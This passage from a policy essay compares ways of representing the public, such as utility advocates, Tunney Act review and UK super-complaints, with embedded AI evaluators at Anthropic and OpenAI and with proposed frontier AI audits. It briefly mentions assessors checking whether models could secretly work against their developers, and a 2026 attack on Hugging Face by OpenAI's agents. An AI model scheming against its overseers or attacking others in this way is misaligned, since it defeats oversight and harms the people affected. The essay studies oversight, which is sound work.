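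The evidence suggests that these offices save customers money. The economist Stephen Littlechild studied Florida from the 1970s to the early 2000s and found that settlements negotiated by the state's advocate accounted for most of the value of the price cuts. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller compared states and found that commissions allowed electricity companies lower profits where an advocate took part. The comparison does not fully separate the advocate's effect from that of local politics, because a state that funds an advocate may also appoint tougher commissioners.

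A governor or attorney general often appoints the head of an advocate's office, which can cost the office its independence, and the legislature can cut its budget if it angers a large employer. Wisconsin and Illinois tried to avoid these problems with Citizens Utility Boards, whose funding comes from voluntary members. The boards recruited members through leaflets in electricity and telephone bills until 1986, when the Supreme Court held that California could not force a utility to carry a consumer group's message in its billing envelopes.

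A vague mandate also leaves an advocate to choose between consumers whose interests conflict. "Consumers" include households and factories, and a lower price for one may mean a higher price for the other. An advocate who fights every price rise may also block maintenance that would prevent a fire ten years later. An AI advocate would face the same conflict between subscribers who want a better model now and bystanders who want more testing, so a legislature would have to say whose interests come first.

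### Judges who review the government's settlements

A public agency can also concede too much to a company. In 1971 the Justice Department settled antitrust cases against ITT, a conglomerate, and many people suspected that the company had won lenient terms by offering money for the Republican convention. Congress responded with the Tunney Act of 1974, which requires the department to publish a proposed settlement of a civil antitrust case, explain its likely effect on competition, accept comments for 60 days and answer them. The company must disclose its lobbying on the settlement. A judge then decides whether approving the settlement is in the public interest.

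This review changed the terms of AT&T's break-up in 1982. Judge Harold Greene refused to approve the settlement until the parties agreed to let the new local telephone companies publish the Yellow Pages and sell telephones. He also insisted that AT&T stay out of electronic publishing on its own lines for at least seven years.

Judges have had less freedom since 1995, when an appeals court overruled a judge who had rejected a settlement with Microsoft. He had objected partly to conduct the government had left out of its complaint. Congress strengthened the Act in 2004, but courts still usually defer to the department. The Act also applies only after the government has sued and agreed to settle, so the public gets no hearing if the department decides not to bring a case.

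### Complaints that a UK authority must answer

In the UK, a consumer organisation that the government has approved for the purpose can make a "super-complaint" that a feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The Competition and Markets Authority, or the industry's regulator, must publish a reasoned answer within 90 days. A group that writes to the US Justice Department to oppose Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has no such right to a reply.

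In 2018 the charity Citizens Advice complained to the Competition and Markets Authority that loyal customers paid about £4 billion a year more than new ones for insurance, mortgages, savings, broadband and mobile phones. The harm was typical of those a dispersed public suffers, since most customers did not know what new customers paid. The authority largely agreed with the complaint. From 2022, the financial regulator banned insurers from charging customers more to renew home or car insurance than an equivalent new customer would pay. The complaint was only part of the reason, because the regulator was already examining home insurance prices.

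A super-complaint costs much less than a lawsuit and doesn't require an injured plaintiff. But the authority can respond that it will take no action, and the organisation that files the complaint may depend on government funding, as Citizens Advice partly does. The ordinary procedure covers only harm to consumers. The Online Safety Act 2023 created a similar procedure for online services that also covers harm to other members of the public, so it is a better model for AI accidents.

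UK ministers have a more powerful tool for mergers. They can intervene on a short list of public-interest grounds, receive advice from the CMA and other regulators, and then approve or block the deal. When 21st Century Fox tried to buy all of the broadcaster Sky, the CMA advised in 2018 that the deal would give the Murdoch family too much influence over news. The minister accepted a plan to sell Sky News to another company, but Comcast outbid Fox for Sky.

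The same power can leave consumers with less protection. In 2008 the competition authority warned that Lloyds TSB's purchase of HBOS, a failing bank, would probably reduce competition. The government added financial stability to the list of grounds and approved the deal. This may have been the right choice in a banking crisis, but it shows that a minister acting for the public can sacrifice one public interest for another. Control over compute or training data is not on the list, and a separate law covers national security.

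### Evaluators inside Anthropic

These public bodies can often demand documents, but they may not know which AI documents to ask for. Independent evaluators know more about AI, and in autumn 2026 two developers began letting them work inside their companies.

Six staff members from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, have had hardware, office space and internal access at Anthropic since October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

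Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that level while it reviews part of Anthropic's August risk report.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The review began before the October arrangement and gave Anthropic wider rights than that arrangement did, including the right to remove any non-public information. METR could still publish its main conclusions. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as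 a year earlier, and found that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

METR also disagreed with its host, Anthropic, about a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

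In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other companies speed up too. That is a reasonable safety argument, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered.

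### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
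| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allow the company to redact confidential information and request delays before publication. It may not ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

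Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly states that OpenAI approves each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access during the six-week pilot. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. The Foundation is the nonprofit meant to oversee OpenAI, but the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early signs that it may lack the staff and access to do so.

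Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, an AI safety research group, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

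These limits make it harder to find problems that the company has not noticed or does not want found. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of its scope. The criticism is strongest for questions about the company itself. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

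### Can invited evaluators represent the public?

An evaluator such as METR can be honest and skilled, but it does not represent the public, who have no right to be consulted and no power to replace it. METR can judge that a particular risk is low, but nobody has authorised it to decide how much risk 200 million people should accept in return for better products.

Money is less of a problem for METR than for some others. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so losing one company's cooperation would not bankrupt it. But it would lose access to that company, which is what it needs most for this work.

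Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would still have a conflict of interest if someone else paid for the evaluations.

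Anthropic has compared the METR team to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). But bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change and that the bank cannot dismiss. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can only publish its findings.

The evaluators are also looking for dangerous models and weak safeguards. They have no instructions to ask why a company refused a customer chips, or whether it has an exclusive licence to a dataset. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), explaining why the company uses evaluators, gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. An evaluator may therefore see the evidence most relevant to control over compute but be unable to publish it.

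### Auditors, escalation and the right to an answer

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose making auditors less dependent on the companies they evaluate. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its compute allocation, governance records and staff. The paper describes four levels of assurance and considers the lowest to be the best current practice. At that level, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

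Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies could not shop for a lenient one, and wait before taking jobs with companies they had audited. A nonprofit would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This arrangement follows the model of the board that has overseen US company auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. It would reduce the danger of capture, but the auditors would cover only the risks of misuse, unintended behaviour, poor security and social harms such as addiction, and not a company's refusal to supply a competitor.

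*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. For urgent problems, it lists options ranging from no formal procedure to having the evaluator tell a senior employee, the company's board or a government body. Only the last option takes the problem outside the company. If the government body had the power to act, an evaluator's private warning could start a public review.

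Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, starts from people's rights in the EU and not from model safety. The risk to those rights is greatest, on this account, when four conditions occur together:

- People need the service to take part in economic or social life.
- The provider is hard to replace.
- Its decisions are opaque.
- Nobody can get an effective review of them.

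This could work as a trigger for reviewing a cloud company or a widely used model. Marciniak calls the aim contestability, meaning that people affected by a decision can understand it, negotiate, change providers or appeal. A choice of two products is not enough if both run on the same cloud. Marciniak proposes that anyone materially affected by an AI-supported decision should get reasons, the relevant evidence and a human decision-maker to appeal to.

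Marciniak's article reviews examples and does not measure how often the four conditions occur together. EU fundamental rights mostly bind governments, so the proposals would need further legislation to reach many private decisions. Individual appeals work better for a job applicant rejected by software than for millions of people who each lose a little. Some of the examples involve people who are not customers, such as Londoners whose new homes face delays because data centres compete for electricity connections. The article recommends public participation in these cases before an authority approves the project.

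### What surveys say about AI companies

Surveys are a cheap way to hear from people who would never file a complaint. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% answered "not too much" or "none at all". In the same survey, 58% were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more worried that it would go too far.

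In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed about 3,100 US adults. When asked to choose between two priorities, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI quickly even if that meant fewer rules. In the same survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety.

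These results support outside review in general. Both surveys predate the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But the questions did not cover who controls chips or data, or how much people would pay for more safety. A person who prefers slower development might still object to letting four companies choose the speed. Surveys can help a reviewer decide which values to take seriously, but they can't show whether a particular agreement is harmful.

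### Comparing the representatives

The table compares the devices as they work now, except for the auditors, whom Brundage and colleagues only propose.

| Device | Who chooses the representative or reviewer | Access to evidence | Power to block | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility consumer advocate | Usually state officials | Can demand documents in a case | None, but can appeal | State government |
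| Tunney Act review | The court system | Government's explanation, comments and any witnesses the judge calls | Can reject a settlement | Higher courts |
| Super-complaint | Minister approves the organisation | Mostly its own research | None, but forces an answer | Its board or members |
| UK merger intervention | The prime minister appoints the minister | Regulators' reports | Can block a merger | Parliament and the courts |
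| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Broad internal access | None | Its own board |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | Limited to agreed projects | None | Their own boards |
| Accredited auditors | Not settled | Deep internal access | None of their own | Accrediting body |

The evaluators have the best access but no power to block a decision, and those with that power usually see only what somebody has prepared for them. It would be better to give the evaluators' unredacted findings to an authority that already has the power to act than to give the evaluators a veto, because a veto would let a private group make public decisions without answering to the public.

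### Who could speak for the public about the pool?

If the four members of the hypothetical pool apply the cap to their own machines, their subscribers could sue, as the plaintiffs in *Buist* have done. The subscribers would argue for larger models. Nobody in their lawsuit would have to represent people who don't subscribe and might be safer with the cap.

In the UK, an approved consumer organisation could make a super-complaint about slower improvement, but it would first have to know about the agreement. The CMA would then have to answer within 90 days, which is one and a half times as long as the pool's longest runs. A minister could not use the merger power, because the members have not merged. In the US, the Tunney Act would let subscribers, the fifth developer and everyone else comment on a settlement, but only if the Justice Department sued the members and then proposed one.

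An evaluator inside one of the members might be the first outsider to notice that the member was following the cap on all its machines. If the same evaluator worked inside all four, it could see that they had the same limit. It would have to avoid passing one member's plans to another, since the members could otherwise use it to coordinate. Under terms like those at Anthropic and OpenAI, it might also have to leave the number of operations out of its report.

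A legislature could fill the gap by creating a public advocate modelled on the utility offices. The advocate would have the right to see the evaluators' unredacted reports and to argue before the agency that reviews the cap. A levy of five cents a year on each of 200 million users would raise $10 million a year without relying on voluntary contributions. If the cap saved each member $500 million a year, the members could easily outspend the advocate, but the agency would at least hear from someone the members had not chosen.

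One advocate could not sensibly argue for both subscribers who want larger models and bystanders who want fewer accidents. The office might need separate lawyers for the two groups, which some legal aid systems provide when clients' interests conflict. The 40,000 speakers of the language missing from the dataset would still need their own right to an explanation, because an advocate for the general public would have little reason to spend its budget on them. The 90-day deadline for answering a super-complaint would be a useful precedent.
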